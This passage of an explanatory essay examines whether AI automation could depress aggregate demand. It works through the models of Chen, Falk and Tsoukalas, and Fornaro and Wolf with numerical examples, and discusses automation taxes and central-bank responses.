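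If prices fall across the whole economy, that can reduce spending in three ways.

**Debts stay fixed when prices fall.** A household earns $5,000 a month, pays $1,500 on its mortgage and spends the remaining $3,500. If its income and all prices fall by 10 percent, it has $3,000 left after the mortgage, which buys what $3,333 used to buy. The household can buy about 5 percent less, even though prices have fallen as much as its pay. Its lender gains because each payment now buys more, but the lender may not spend the gain.

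Some borrowers will stop paying their debts. Chen considers a borrower whose income is 50 percent higher than their debt payments and who has a 2.1 percent chance of defaulting within a year. In Chen's formula, a permanent 20 percent cut in income raises that chance to 18.1 percent, and a 30 percent cut raises it to 40.3 percent. Albrecht conceded that downward spirals sometimes happen but thought Citrini had given no specific reason to expect one. The defaults in Citrini's story are such a reason, though Chen notes that a wider crisis would also require losses to hit many borrowers at once and lenders to be unable to renegotiate.

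If customers expect a car to cost less next year, some will put off buying it. A steady fall in the price of one product doesn't always make people wait. For example, people kept buying computers as they got cheaper. A general fall in prices is more dangerous because it makes holding cash more rewarding and borrowing more expensive in real terms.

**Wages are slow to fall.** A restaurant that has to cut its prices by 10 percent while paying the same wages has less money for its other expenses, so it may lay off staff. If it cuts wages instead, its staff find it harder to pay their debts. Workers who keep their jobs and their pay gain from lower prices, and their extra spending offsets some of the damage.

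### Chen's stress test

Chen's model, dated March 2026, is a stress test, which means it explores what would happen under harsh assumptions. It gives ghost GDP a precise definition:

ghost GDP = growth of output − growth of total labour income.

Because the labour share is labour income divided by output, ghost GDP is the rate at which the labour share is falling. This definition avoids Albrecht's objection, since no income disappears. But it doesn't show whether demand is too weak. In the 100-unit economy, the labour share falls from 60 to 50 percent whether investment fills the gap or output drops to 80, so ghost GDP is the same in both cases.

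Chen also predicts that a falling labour share will reduce the velocity of money, which is output in current prices divided by the money supply. Velocity in the United States fell from 2.19 in 1997 to 1.41 in 2025. Chen considers this consistent with the model, but velocity falls whenever the money supply grows faster than output in current prices, even if the labour share stays the same.

The model's main equation describes Citrini's loop:

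change in labour share = new-task creation − displacement − β × sales shortfall,

where β measures how strongly disappointing sales push companies to automate. Chen describes three regimes:

- If new tasks appear faster than AI displaces workers, the labour share holds steady or rises.
- If displacement is faster but AI improves slowly enough, the labour share falls and settles at a lower level.
- If AI improves faster than a certain threshold, the loop takes over and the labour share falls to zero unless the government acts.

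All three are conceivable, but the printed proof doesn't establish the threshold. Chen asks what happens if the labour share moves slightly away from a steady level. The answer depends on a number called an eigenvalue, λ. If λ is negative, the disturbance fades, and if it is positive, the disturbance grows. The printed formula is

λ = −(D − R + F),

where D is the strength of displacement, R is the response of new-task creation to better AI, and F is β times workers' propensity to consume.

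In this formula, a larger D makes λ more negative, so faster displacement makes the economy more stable. Chen claims the opposite in the text. With Chen's values of 0.12 for D and 0.255 for F, λ is about −0.38 if R is left out, and doubling D changes it to about −0.50. A stronger demand feedback also makes the economy more stable in the formula, although that feedback is supposed to drive the crisis.

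Chen says the threshold comes from setting λ to zero, but the printed threshold doesn't follow from that step. The printed threshold also conflicts with the simulations. With Chen's parameter values, it is AI improvement of about 44 percent a year. The "extreme" run uses 40 percent, which is below the threshold, so the labour share should settle, yet Chen presents that run as explosive.

The main equation gives a different answer if output, wages and companies' sales expectations stay fixed. In that case, λ is β times the gap between workers' and owners' propensities to consume, or 0.3 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.21. Because λ is positive, a small fall in the labour share would cause further falls however slowly AI improved, and there would be no threshold. In practice, lower wages would make workers cheaper to keep. Companies would also learn to expect weaker sales, and because Chen measures the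 shortfall against expected sales, this part of the loop would die out.

The simulations also depend on debatable numbers. In them, consumption falls by 5 to 12 percent over a decade if AI improves by 20 percent a year and governments do nothing. Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with randomly chosen settings. In the median run, new work absorbed the displaced workers, but about 14 percent of runs produced a demand shortfall of more than 30 percent. The 14 percent depends on the range of settings Chen chose, so it is not the probability of an AI slump.

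Chen assumes owners spend 15 cents of each extra dollar, but acknowledges estimates of 30 to 40 cents. At 35 cents, moving 10 units of income from workers to owners would cut consumption by 5 units instead of 7.

Chen's wage data offer only weak support for the loop. Across 22 occupation groups, pay grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in the groups more exposed to AI. But pay in those groups had also grown more slowly between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI was widely used, and the further slowdown was too small to distinguish from chance.

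## Can competition push firms to automate away their own customers?

Citrini's memo said of its fictional layoffs, "Each company's individual response was rational. The collective result was catastrophic." Albrecht replied that what is true for one company is not a prediction about the economy, and that Citrini had not specifically explained why the usual market feedback would fail. In March 2026, Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University offered an explanation in *The AI Layoff Trap*.

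One argument is that a firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving but bears only a small part of the resulting loss in sales, because the worker spends less at many other firms too. Economists call the sales those other firms lose a demand externality. Firms can therefore gain by laying people off even when they see that layoffs are shrinking their market.

### How the model works

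The model has N identical firms in one sector. Each firm starts with people doing all its tasks and chooses what share of them to give to AI. The firms choose at the same time, and they all know how layoffs affect sales. Three numbers describe what happens when a firm automates one more task:

- **The cost saving, s,** is the wage minus the cost of AI. With a wage of 1 and an AI cost of 0.3, s is 0.7.
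- **The lost spending, ℓ,** is the income the worker fails to replace, times the share of income that workers spend in the sector. If new jobs or benefits replace 30 percent of the wage, and workers spend half their income in the sector, ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.
- **The integration cost** rises as firms move on to harder tasks. A firm that has already automated a share α of its tasks pays kα to integrate the next one. In this example k is 1.

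The firms sell the same product at the same price, so they split the sector's revenue equally, and each bears ℓ/N of the lost spending. With seven firms, that is 0.05 per task. A firm automates until integrating the next task costs as much as the firm gains from it:

competitive rate = (s − ℓ/N) / k = 0.7 − 0.05 = 65 percent of tasks.

If the firms chose together to maximise their total profit, they would count all of the lost spending:

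joint optimum = (s − ℓ) / k = 0.7 − 0.35 = 35 percent.

The gap between the two is

ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k = 0.35 × 6/7 = 30 percentage points.

Suppose seven competing firms have each automated half their tasks. Automating the next task saves a firm 0.7 but costs it 0.5 in integration and 0.05 in lost sales, so it gains 0.15. Its six rivals also lose 0.05 each, or 0.30 in total, which leaves the seven firms together 0.15 worse off. But a firm that held back would give up its own gain and still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs.

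The table shows the results per task position, rounded. It adds an assumption that customers from outside the sector spend 0.6 per position.

| | No automation | Joint optimum | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Workers' income | 1.000 | 0.755 | 0.545 |
| Firms' revenue | 1.100 | 0.978 | 0.873 |
| Firms' costs | 1.000 | 0.816 | 0.756 |
| Profit | 0.100 | 0.161 | 0.116 |

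Under competition, automation raises profit by 0.016, when it could have raised it by 0.061. Competition therefore eliminates about three-quarters of the firms' potential gain, and workers lose much more.

Firms can also end up poorer than they were before AI, but only if AI saves them less. Suppose AI costs 0.8, so s is only 0.2, and integration is free. Each firm gains 0.15 per task by automating and loses 0.30 because its rivals do the same. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off.

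In *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.*, the writer John Ganz (2026) sees this as an example of Karl Marx's idea of coercive competition. Marx thought competition forces firms to do things that make sense for each of them but damage the conditions capitalism as a whole depends on.

In the model, a few competing firms automate nearly as much as a thousand would. A monopolist would automate 35 percent of tasks, two firms 52.5 percent, seven firms 65 percent and a thousand firms just under 70 percent, so adding a second firm causes about half of the increase. The monopolist limits automation only because the model has one sector. A real monopolist would ignore what its workers used to spend on other industries' goods.

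### Which policies change the incentive

In this model, a policy slows automation only if it makes automating the next task unprofitable. A tax on profits doesn't do that. If the government takes half of all profit, the gain of 0.15 falls to 0.075, so the firm still profits from automating.

A basic income doesn't either. Employed and unemployed people receive the same payment, so each layoff still removes 0.35 of spending. Falk and Tsoukalas limit this result to an unconditional payment funded from general revenue. Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* accepts that the trap is real but argues the finding about basic income rests on a flawed assumption.

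Even if the finding is right, it doesn't settle whether a basic income could prevent a slump. When firms automate 65 percent of tasks, workers' income falls by 0.455 per task position. A basic income of that amount would restore all the spending they lost, although it wouldn't save any jobs. The firms' profits could not pay for it, because most of their wage savings go toward buying and integrating AI.

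Retraining makes automation less harmful without slowing it. If displaced workers replace 60 percent of their lost income, ℓ falls to 0.20. Firms then automate slightly more, 67 percent of tasks, because layoffs reduce their sales less. But the joint optimum rises to 50 percent, so the gap between the two shrinks.

Worker shareholding gives some profit to people who spend it in the sector. This makes each firm bear more of the damage it does to demand. But even if workers received all the profit, firms would still automate 61 percent of tasks. Firms would not share profits voluntarily, because each dollar they gave up would bring back only about 7 cents in sales.

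If displaced workers find better-paid jobs, earning say 20 percent more than before, the externality reverses. Each layoff adds to spending, but most of the benefit goes to rivals, so firms automate too little. The right policy would then be a subsidy for automation. Falk and Tsoukalas think this case is unlikely soon, because workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

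| Change to the example | Firms automate | Joint optimum | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Basic income or profit tax | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Workers replace 60% of lost income | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% | 26 |
| Displaced workers earn 20% more | 71% | 80% | −9 |
| Automation tax of 0.30 per task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

Firms could try to agree to limit automation. If four of the seven agreed, they would automate 50 percent of tasks and the other three would stay at 65 percent. But each member would gain by breaking the agreement, and the others would struggle to notice because they can't see how a rival organises its work.

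In *The AI Layoff Trap*, a firm gains by automating no matter what it believes its rivals will do. This makes the problem harder to solve than the one in the "big push" model that Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny published in 1989. In that model, one modern factory in a poor country may lose money for lack of customers, while many factories built together would create customers for one another. Investors' trust that others will build too can be enough to get the factories built.

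### The automation tax

Falk and Tsoukalas's remedy is an automation tax, a charge on each task that a firm moves from a worker to a machine. The charge equals the sales that other firms lose:

tax = ℓ(1 − 1/N) = 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30 per task.

The firm already bears the other 0.05 itself. With the tax, the competitive rate becomes 0.7 − 0.30 − 0.05, or 35 percent.

Whether firms gain from the tax depends on who gets the money. At 35 percent automation, the tax raises 0.105 per task position. If the government refunds it to firms in equal lump sums, profit is 0.061 higher than with no automation, as in the joint optimum. If the government instead pays it to displaced workers, who spend half of it in the sector, profit is about 0.005 higher, which is less than the 0.016 gain firms made without any tax. Workers gain either way because more of them keep their jobs.

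The government would also have to know how many tasks each firm has automated. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records, purchasing records and audits. These would work best for an established firm that is shrinking its staff, because a start-up that uses AI from its first day has no earlier payroll for comparison. Falk and Tsoukalas also warn that a country acting alone could drive automation abroad, and they suggest border charges like those used in carbon policy.

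The Sling, which publishes on competition policy, makes a similar case for a special levy on AI companies that the government could reduce if fears about jobs proved exaggerated. If the levy raised the price of AI, firms would automate less, but they would also use less of the AI that helps workers without replacing them. If it fell only on AI companies' profits, it might not slow automation at all. Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes all new taxes of this kind and complains in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (2026) that they are becoming a cross-party consensus.

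### What the model leaves out

**Lower prices help other customers.** In the baseline model, the sector produces as much after the layoffs as before, because AI produces exactly what the workers did. Lost spending only lowers the price, from 1.10 to about 0.87 in the example. The baseline therefore has no slump caused by weak demand, but there would be one if prices were slow to fall and firms cut production instead.

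Over-automation harms both workers and owners, but customers from outside the sector gain from the lower price, so not everyone is worse off. These customers' spending of 0.6 buys 0.55 units with no automation, 0.61 at the joint optimum and 0.69 under competition. The joint optimum is calculated without counting their gains.

**Owners could spend more.** Falk and Tsoukalas assume in their baseline that owners spend nothing in the sector. They argue that rich people already have all the everyday goods they want and spend extra income on luxuries, which mass-market firms can't quickly switch to making. In an extension, owners can spend part of their profit in the sector. If they spent half, firms in the example would automate 61 percent of tasks, and the gap would shrink only from 30 points to 26. Owners' spending helps little because automation beyond the joint optimum reduces total profit,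 which leaves owners with less to spend.

**The model leaves out spending in the sector by those paid for AI and integration.** At 65 percent automation, firms save 0.65 in wages but pay 0.195 for AI and 0.211 for integration. If those who received the AI payments spent half of them in the sector, as workers do with their wages, the gap would shrink to 17 points. If those who received the integration payments also spent half of them there, competing firms would automate too little instead of too much. They would stop at 72 percent, although automating everything would be in their joint interest.

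Some of these payments may go to displaced workers and already be counted in the 30 percent of lost income they replace. Some integration costs may be wasted time that nobody gets paid for. The result still depends heavily on assuming that money spent on AI does not come back as sales.

**Wages could fall.** Lower wages make workers cheaper to keep. Falk and Tsoukalas consider a case in which wages drop by half a percent for each percentage point of automation. Firms then automate 44 percent of tasks, compared with a joint optimum of 26 percent. The gap is smaller than when wages were fixed, so falling wages save some jobs. But they don't save demand in this case, because wages are 22 percent lower and total worker income is 0.54, almost the same as with fixed wages.

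**Better AI can widen or close the gap.** Suppose AI produces 20 percent more per task than a person. Each firm then automates partly to take customers from its rivals, and the automation rate rises to about 77 percent. No firm gains market share, because they all do the same. The joint optimum stays at 35 percent because it is measured only in money and leaves out the value of the sector's output, which rises by about 15 percent. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates what consumers gain in this case.

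If AI instead becomes easier to integrate, so that k falls from 1 to 0.65, competing firms automate everything, while the joint optimum is 54 percent. If k falls to 0.35, the joint optimum is also 100 percent. Workers are left with 30 percent of their old income, but firms no longer have a shared interest in slowing down. This may be the more relevant case for transformative AI. The argument for restraint would then have to depend on harm to workers or a wider slump, not on firms' own profits.

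The model has no investment and no central bank, so it leaves out ways the rest of the economy could respond. Falk and Tsoukalas accept that in an economy without frictions, owners' extra saving would push interest rates down, and other people would borrow and spend the money. They argue that this fails when rates are already near zero or when workers' losses are permanent.

Falk and Tsoukalas model one sector over one period, with identical firms. They consider these simplifications conservative, or likely to understate the problem, because layoffs in one industry also reduce spending in others. But a wider model would include the people who build data centres and the customers who gain from cheaper goods, and both would make the problem smaller.

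How much income displaced workers replace is just as uncertain. Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, uses comparative advantage, as Albrecht did, to argue that people will keep working even if machines are better at everything. That is a reason to expect displaced workers to find other work, but they could still earn 30 percent of their old pay or 120 percent. In this model, the share of income they replace determines whether firms automate too much or too little.

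### Other reasons to automate too much

Even a firm with no competitors might automate more than is good for the economy. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, study displaced workers who take a long time to find new work and can't borrow enough to get by in the meantime. Firms ignore this hardship when they decide to automate. Here, the reason to slow automation is to protect workers, whereas Falk and Tsoukalas's firms would profit from slowing down even if nobody cared about workers. Loans or income support for displaced workers would directly address the harm Beraja and Zorzi describe.

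A monopolist can also shrink the economy. *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (2024) models a firm with no competitors for either customers or workers. Once AI becomes productive enough, the firm replaces its whole workforce, and its profit rises while total production falls. *Beware profit-driven automation that shrinks the economy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar conclusion and suggests transfers that grow with output, though its author has little confidence that the model describes the real world. These results are consistent with the claim that a monopolist avoids the layoff trap, because Falk and Tsoukalas's monopolist chooses the level of automation that maximises profit, which need not maximise production.

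Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a weakness in the economy, not a crisis already under way. They expect the trap to be worst in industries with many competing firms and very capable AI, and they suggest watching customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. The warning sign is profits falling during mass layoffs, since cost-cutting technology normally raises profits. This test could miss the trap, because profits still rise slightly in the example above. It could also give a false alarm, since an ordinary recession brings layoffs and falling profits too.

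## When does automation reduce spending across a whole economy?

Fornaro and Wolf model a whole economy, including the investment and the central bank that the layoff trap leaves out. In their model, automation can still cause a slump. In their main example, machines take over 3 percent of all tasks. Output could eventually rise by 10 percent, but output falls by 7 percent if the inflation-adjusted interest rate doesn't change.

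### Workers, owners and tasks

Firms in the model produce goods by completing many tasks. Some tasks require people. Machines can do the rest more cheaply, so firms automate every task they can, and better AI lets them automate more. Firms spend the same amount on each task, so if machines do 40 percent of tasks, the owners of capital receive 40 percent of income.

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, nine-tenths of households are workers, who own nothing and spend their whole wage. The other tenth own all the capital. These owners value wealth for its own sake, and they save a larger part of each extra dollar as they get richer. With the model's parameter values, doubling their wealth would raise their consumption by only about 13 percent if the interest rate stayed the same.

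Money wages adjust slowly, so total spending determines how many people have jobs. Unemployment gradually pushes wages down, but this doesn't end the slump because competing firms cut their prices in line with wages, so workers get no cheaper relative to the goods they make. A lower inflation-adjusted interest rate would help, but Fornaro and Wolf first assume that the central bank keeps it fixed, to see what automation does without a policy response.

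### Why output falls

Let Y be output and J the share that goes to owners. Workers spend all their wages, so Kalecki's equation applies:

JY = owners' consumption + investment.

Both terms on the right depend only on the interest rate and on owners' income. Owners consume according to the interest rate and their wealth, and their wealth is the value of the income their capital earns. Firms likewise choose how much capital to maintain by comparing the income they expect from it with the interest rate. If that rate is fixed, only one level of owners' income balances the equation. Automation doesn't change that level, so

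old capital share × old output = new capital share × new output,

and therefore

new output ÷ old output = old capital share ÷ new capital share.

Owners receive the same amount of income but a larger share of the total, so the total must be smaller. Output in the 100-unit economy fell by the same rule, to 40/50 of its old level, or 80 units.

### From 40 percent to 43

Fornaro and Wolf raise the capital share from 40 to 43 percent. The table shows what their parameters imply once the economy has settled, with output starting at 100.

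| | Before | Interest rate fixed | Full employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93.0 | 110 |
| Wages | 60 | 53.0 | 62.7 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 40 | 47.3 |
| Owners' consumption | 10.7 | 10.7 | 11.3 |
| Investment | 29.3 | 29.3 | 36.0 |

The fall in employment takes a few more steps:

1. Output falls to 40/43 of its old level, a drop of 7.0 percent.
2. Workers receive 57 percent of 93.0, which is 53.0. The wage bill is therefore 11.6 percent below its old level of 60.
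3. Owners require a return of 5.5 percent a year, and 15 percent of their capital wears out each year, so a machine worth $100 has to earn $20.50. At that price, a machine does a task for 23 percent less than a worker.
4. Automating 3 percent of tasks reduces firms' total costs by about 0.8 percent, once they shift towards the cheaper tasks. Competition turns the saving into lower prices. Owners' required return hasn't changed, so the gain goes to people who still have jobs. Labour is 57 percent of costs, so the real wage rises by 0.8/0.57, or 1.4 percent.
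5. The wage bill is 0.884 of its old level and the wage is 1.014 of its old level. Employment is 0.884/1.014 = 0.872, a fall of 12.8 percent.

About one job in eight disappears, while everyone who keeps a job gets a small raise.

The firms that automate sell cheaper products, and with these numbers their sales rise 21 percent while other firms' sales fall 7 to 8 percent. Fornaro and Wolf show that even the automating firms could lose sales if the cost saving were small enough, a result they call a paradox of productivity, but this doesn't happen in their own example.

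The slump also limits how much the economy can produce. Investment stays at 29.3, so firms never build the extra machines that would raise potential output by 10 percent. Without them, potential output rises by only 0.6 percent. A statistician would measure output about 7.5 percent below potential, and could easily miss that it might have reached 110.

### How a small gap becomes a large slump

The formula gives the size of the slump but not the steps that lead to it. If firms keep investment at 29.3, workers spend 3 units less just after the shift and owners spend about 0.1 more, which leaves a gap of 2.9. Each unit of lost output then reduces spending by another 0.59, and output ends up 7 units lower.

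If investment can change, firms that expected output to stay at 100 would want more machines and would invest another 2.2 units, shrinking the initial gap to 0.7. But every lost sale now reduces investment as well as wages, so output again falls by 7. That is about ten times the initial gap, compared with a multiplier of only 4 in the 100-unit economy.

This makes the 7 percent figure less convincing. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, firms foresee the slump perfectly, so they never start building. The central bank also has to keep its inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged while one worker in eight loses a job. Fornaro and Wolf present the example as a check that the effect could be large, and they call their estimate of AI's productivity gains highly speculative. It lies between Daron Acemoglu's estimate of about 1 percent over a decade and much more optimistic ones.

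### Do owners really spend less?

Fornaro and Wolf assume that owners initially spend 1 cent of each extra dollar of wealth, close to the 0.8 cents that Beach and colleagues estimated for the top fifth of American earners. The assumption comes from work by Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi, who found in *The Saving Glut of the Rich* (2020) that the top 1 percent of Americans had greatly increased their saving since the early 1980s. Much of this money financed borrowing by other households and the government instead of new investment.

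Inequality rose for decades without causing a permanent slump, partly because other people borrowed and spent what the rich saved. But borrowers then owe interest to savers, who spend less of that money than the borrowers would have. Mian, Straub and Sufi call the result "indebted demand", and Imas sees AI as a more extreme version of the same shift.

Studies of windfalls can mislead here, because people save much of a one-off gain that they would spend if they expected it every year. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, builds on work by Straub, who estimated in 2019 that a household with 1 percent more lasting income consumes only about 0.7 percent more. By that rule, a household with ten times the lasting income of another consumes about five times as much. If the poorer household spends 90 percent of its income, the richer one spends 45 percent, and would spend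 about 32 cents of an extra dollar of lasting income. That last figure matches the earlier rough estimate for spending out of AI profits.

The evidence for Fornaro and Wolf's other assumption, that workers spend everything, is weaker. Beach and colleagues estimate that households as a whole spend 65 cents of each extra dollar. If workers spent that much and owners spent 32 cents, moving 3 units of income from workers to owners would open a spending gap of about 1 unit. With investment fixed, output would still fall, but by about 2 percent instead of 7.

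Whether a shift from wages to profits raises or lowers spending depends on who the owners are. *The Best of Times, the Worst of Times*, an article on the macroeconomics of robotics, starts from the fact that older people own most financial wealth and tend to run it down, while the young save out of their wages. Such a shift would then reduce national saving. But owners in the same country can differ, since a retired teacher may be selling shares while a billionaire of the same age is buying them. AI profits that reach pension funds would support more spending than profits that go to a few founders.

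*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, by Erhan Bayraktar, describes one scenario in which automation lowers consumption and capital and another in which it raises both. Here too, breadth of ownership is one of the factors that separate the two scenarios. Bayraktar places today's economy near the boundary between them.

Income and wealth also don't fully predict how much a household spends. Many households own a house but have little cash, so they spend most of any extra income. Fornaro and Wolf leave such households out. They cite Hyunjoon Lim's *Automation, Income Distribution, and Aggregate Demand in a Two-Asset HANK Model* (2026) as a variant of their idea. Two-asset HANK models usually separate cash from assets that are costly to sell, so they can include these households.

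### If almost all wages disappear

Fornaro and Wolf study a fall of 3 percentage points in labour's share of income. Imas considers a fall from 60 percent to 5 percent, in a simpler model with no investment. In that model, people buy a fixed amount regardless of income, initially worth 38 percent of total income. On top of that, workers spend 90 cents of each dollar they earn and owners spend 20 cents.

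At the start, the average dollar of income leads to 62 cents of spending and the fixed amount of spending is 38, so output is 38/(1 − 0.62) = 100. After the shift, the average dollar leads to only 23.5 cents of spending. Prices drop by 30 percent, but people already have most of what they want, so the fixed amount rises only to 40. Output falls to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52.

Imas thinks the labour share would have to collapse before output fell, but how far it would have to fall depends heavily on how much more people buy when goods get cheaper. If the fixed amount rises only to 40, as in the example, output falls once the labour share drops below 57 percent. If the fixed amount rises by half, to 57, output falls only once the labour share drops below 33 percent. The fixed amount would have to double to offset the full collapse in wages.

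Output falls further, to about 37, if the example includes investment that starts at 15 percent of output and shrinks along with sales. Imas's best reason for doubting this outcome is that rich owners would probably find new things to want, such as treatments that extend life. Providing those treatments would require building clinics and laboratories, which would revive investment too.

### When workers can't afford to save

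Output can also fall because an economy saves too little. In "Robots Are Us", Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo Lagarda and Jeffrey Sachs imagine people who work when young, live off their savings when old, and leave nothing to their children. The young either write software or provide services that machines can't.

Then software starts to last longer. Coders are in great demand at first, because their work stays useful for years. Wages rise, the young save more, and the economy builds more capital. But old software piles up, and firms need fewer people to write new code. Kotlikoff describes this as coders competing with dead coders, whose software is still in use. Coders move into services, which pushes down wages there too. The next generation has less to save, so the economy has less capital and wages fall again.

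In one simulation that Imas reports, the young save little. National income first rises by 7.8 percent, then ends up 4.2 percent below where it started. The capital stock falls by 65 percent and wages fall by 25 percent. In another simulation with much higher saving, the same technology leaves people permanently better off.

Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda get a similar result in *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*. In their model, more productive robots can reduce total output after a generation and leave all later generations worse off, because the robots compete with workers and lower their wages.

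In "Robots Are Us", firms sell everything they make, but future workers can't afford to save enough to maintain the capital stock. Kotlikoff describes this as demand limiting supply, though it differs from Fornaro and Wolf's slump. Extra consumption would put people back to work in that slump, but in "Robots Are Us" it would leave them with even less capital later. Interest rates also differ, because scarce capital earns a high return in "Robots Are Us", while too much saving pushes the natural interest rate down in Fornaro and Wolf's theory.

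The result in "Robots Are Us" would weaken if owners passed their wealth on instead of spending it before they died. Kotlikoff sees little evidence that people care much about their heirs' finances. But the saving of the top 1 percent, who are the people most likely to own AI companies, suggests that they do leave wealth behind, whatever their motive. Governments would also have decades to respond to the decline, because each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years.

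In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that under plausible conditions a government could tax some of the winners' gains without discouraging production, and use the money to make up workers' losses. They also describe two ways technology can cause unemployment. Employers may keep wages too high for everyone to find work because well-paid staff work harder, or workers may need time to move to new jobs. Neither kind of unemployment starts with weak spending, but compensating workers would still raise spending. In Fornaro and Wolf's economy, transferring 3 percent of output to workers would be enough to return their share to 60 percent.

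### When expected growth comes first

In Caballero's model, owners also save more as they get richer, but there is no slump because the interest rate is free to move and investment absorbs whatever people save. Wealthier owners accept a lower return, which makes a much larger stock of capital worth holding. The economy can therefore settle with either little capital and hardly any AI, or a great deal of both.

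Starting from the low level, investors who judge AI's returns correctly will never build enough to reach the high one. They get there only if they are too optimistic for a while:

- Investors overestimate the return on AI, and share prices rise.
- High prices encourage firms to build. Owners cut their own consumption to pay for it, and the interest rate rises because so many projects compete for funds.
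- Returns disappoint, and share prices fall.
- If firms have already built enough, the capital stays in use and the interest rate settles below its original level. If the disappointment comes too early, the economy slides back to where it began.

In the model, workers end up with a smaller share of income but higher wages. While AI spreads, firms add ordinary equipment alongside it, and wages hold steady. Once AI runs into limits such as the supply of power or data, further equipment makes each worker more productive and wages rise. Workers therefore never have to cut their spending, which is the first step in the slump Fornaro and Wolf describe. The model also has no mass layoffs, so it can't show whether investment would make up for them.

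Caballero cites research showing that long-term bond yields fall around major AI releases, which fits his prediction of lower interest rates in the long run. The finding fits Fornaro and Wolf's model just as well, since automation eventually lowers the natural interest rate in their model too.

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) use AI companies' investment to estimate how much growth those companies expect. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and the paper puts the total at $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027. For that spending to break even, productivity in the AI sector would have to rise to about 2.7 times its earlier level. The paper estimates that the prospect of further jumps in productivity raises the safe interest rate by about half a percentage point,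 whereas a shortage of demand would lower it.

Their method assumes that wages and financing adjust smoothly, so it can't rule out a slump. But it shows that AI can add to spending before it has replaced many workers. Fornaro and Wolf note that strong growth prospects could also raise owners' consumption.

Their example gives a rough idea of the investment needed. If other investment is unchanged, lost wages open a gap of 2.9 percent of output, so spending rises at once if new AI investment exceeds that. On Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five companies' investment grows from 1.2 percent of American GDP in 2025 to 3.4 percent in 2027, an increase of 2.2 points that would fill about three-quarters of the gap. The true contribution would be smaller, because the companies also build in other countries and import much of their equipment.

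Expected growth therefore raises spending straight away if firms start building before they lay people off, the technology needs a lot of new equipment, and lenders will finance it. Spending falls if layoffs come first, if firms can replace workers using existing data centres, or if they doubt that anyone will buy the extra output. Even then, a large enough drop in the interest rate could offset the fall.

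An investment boom can also turn into a shortfall of demand when the building ends. The economy in Fornaro and Wolf's model needs extra capital worth 45 units to reach an output of 110. Building it over ten years would add an average of 4.5 units of spending a year, enough to outweigh the early loss of wages. But once the machines are in place, households and firms would want to spend only about 108 at the old interest rate, while the economy could produce 110.

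## Could central banks and governments prevent the slump?

In Fornaro and Wolf's main example, output falls by 7 percent because the central bank leaves its inflation-adjusted interest rate at 5.5 percent. If the bank instead sets whatever rate keeps everyone employed, the same automation eventually raises output by 10 percent.

The boom starts when firms order the machines that automation has made profitable, because they expect to sell everything they can make. At first these orders exceed the spending that workers cut, and the central bank has to raise its interest rate to stop the economy overheating. Once firms have built most of the machines, the rate has to settle below where it started.

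The size of that gap can be worked out from the model's final figures. Firms spend 36 units a year replacing the 15 percent of capital that wears out, so the capital must be worth 240. It earns owners 47.3 units, or 19.7 percent, which leaves 4.7 percent after wear. A difference of only 0.8 percentage points in the interest rate therefore separates a 7 percent slump from a 10 percent boom. The response is so strong because a lower rate raises both investment and owners' spending, and the multiplier then enlarges the effect. The model is better evidence for the direction of policy's effect than for its size.

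### Inflation comes first

Automation reduces the demand for labour, so firms will keep everyone employed only if wages fall relative to the prices of the goods workers make. Employers rarely cut wages in dollar terms, so prices have to rise instead.

Suppose all the automation in the example happens at once. Labour's share falls from 60 to 57 percent, and until firms install more machines, the economy can produce only 100.6 units. Workers then receive 57.3 units instead of 60, a fall of 4.4 percent. If dollar wages stay the same, prices must rise by 4.6 percent. Fornaro and Wolf assume that automation arrives more gradually, and with their parameters prices rise by about 2 percent in the first year. Inflation later dips slightly below target as new machines make workers more productive.

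To prevent the early inflation, a central bank would have to keep interest rates higher. With the same parameters, holding prices steady would eliminate about 4 percent of jobs in the first year.

In the example, prices would fall only if the machines immediately raised potential output by more than 5 percent. Machines that replace people while barely raising productivity, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technologies," are therefore the most likely to cause inflation.

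### What Federal Reserve officials expect

By contrast, Kevin Warsh, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 2026, wrote in November 2025 that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force", according to *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy* (Lenzu, 2026). GlobeSt (2026) reported that Warsh thought an AI-driven surge in productivity justified lower interest rates, while Fed governor Michael Barr warned that greater efficiency might not reduce prices soon.

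Lenzu, an economist at the New York Fed, argues that AI lowers inflation only if it raises productivity faster than it raises firms' costs. Firms that adopt AI must first reorganise work, clean up data and train staff, so productivity can fall before it rises. Many studies measure productivity by revenue, so a firm that uses AI to charge customers more looks more productive.

People who expect AI to make them richer may spend more before it does. Lenzu cites research by Iñaki Aldasoro and other economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which found that AI tends to raise inflation temporarily if people anticipate the gains, and is more likely to lower it if the gains surprise them.

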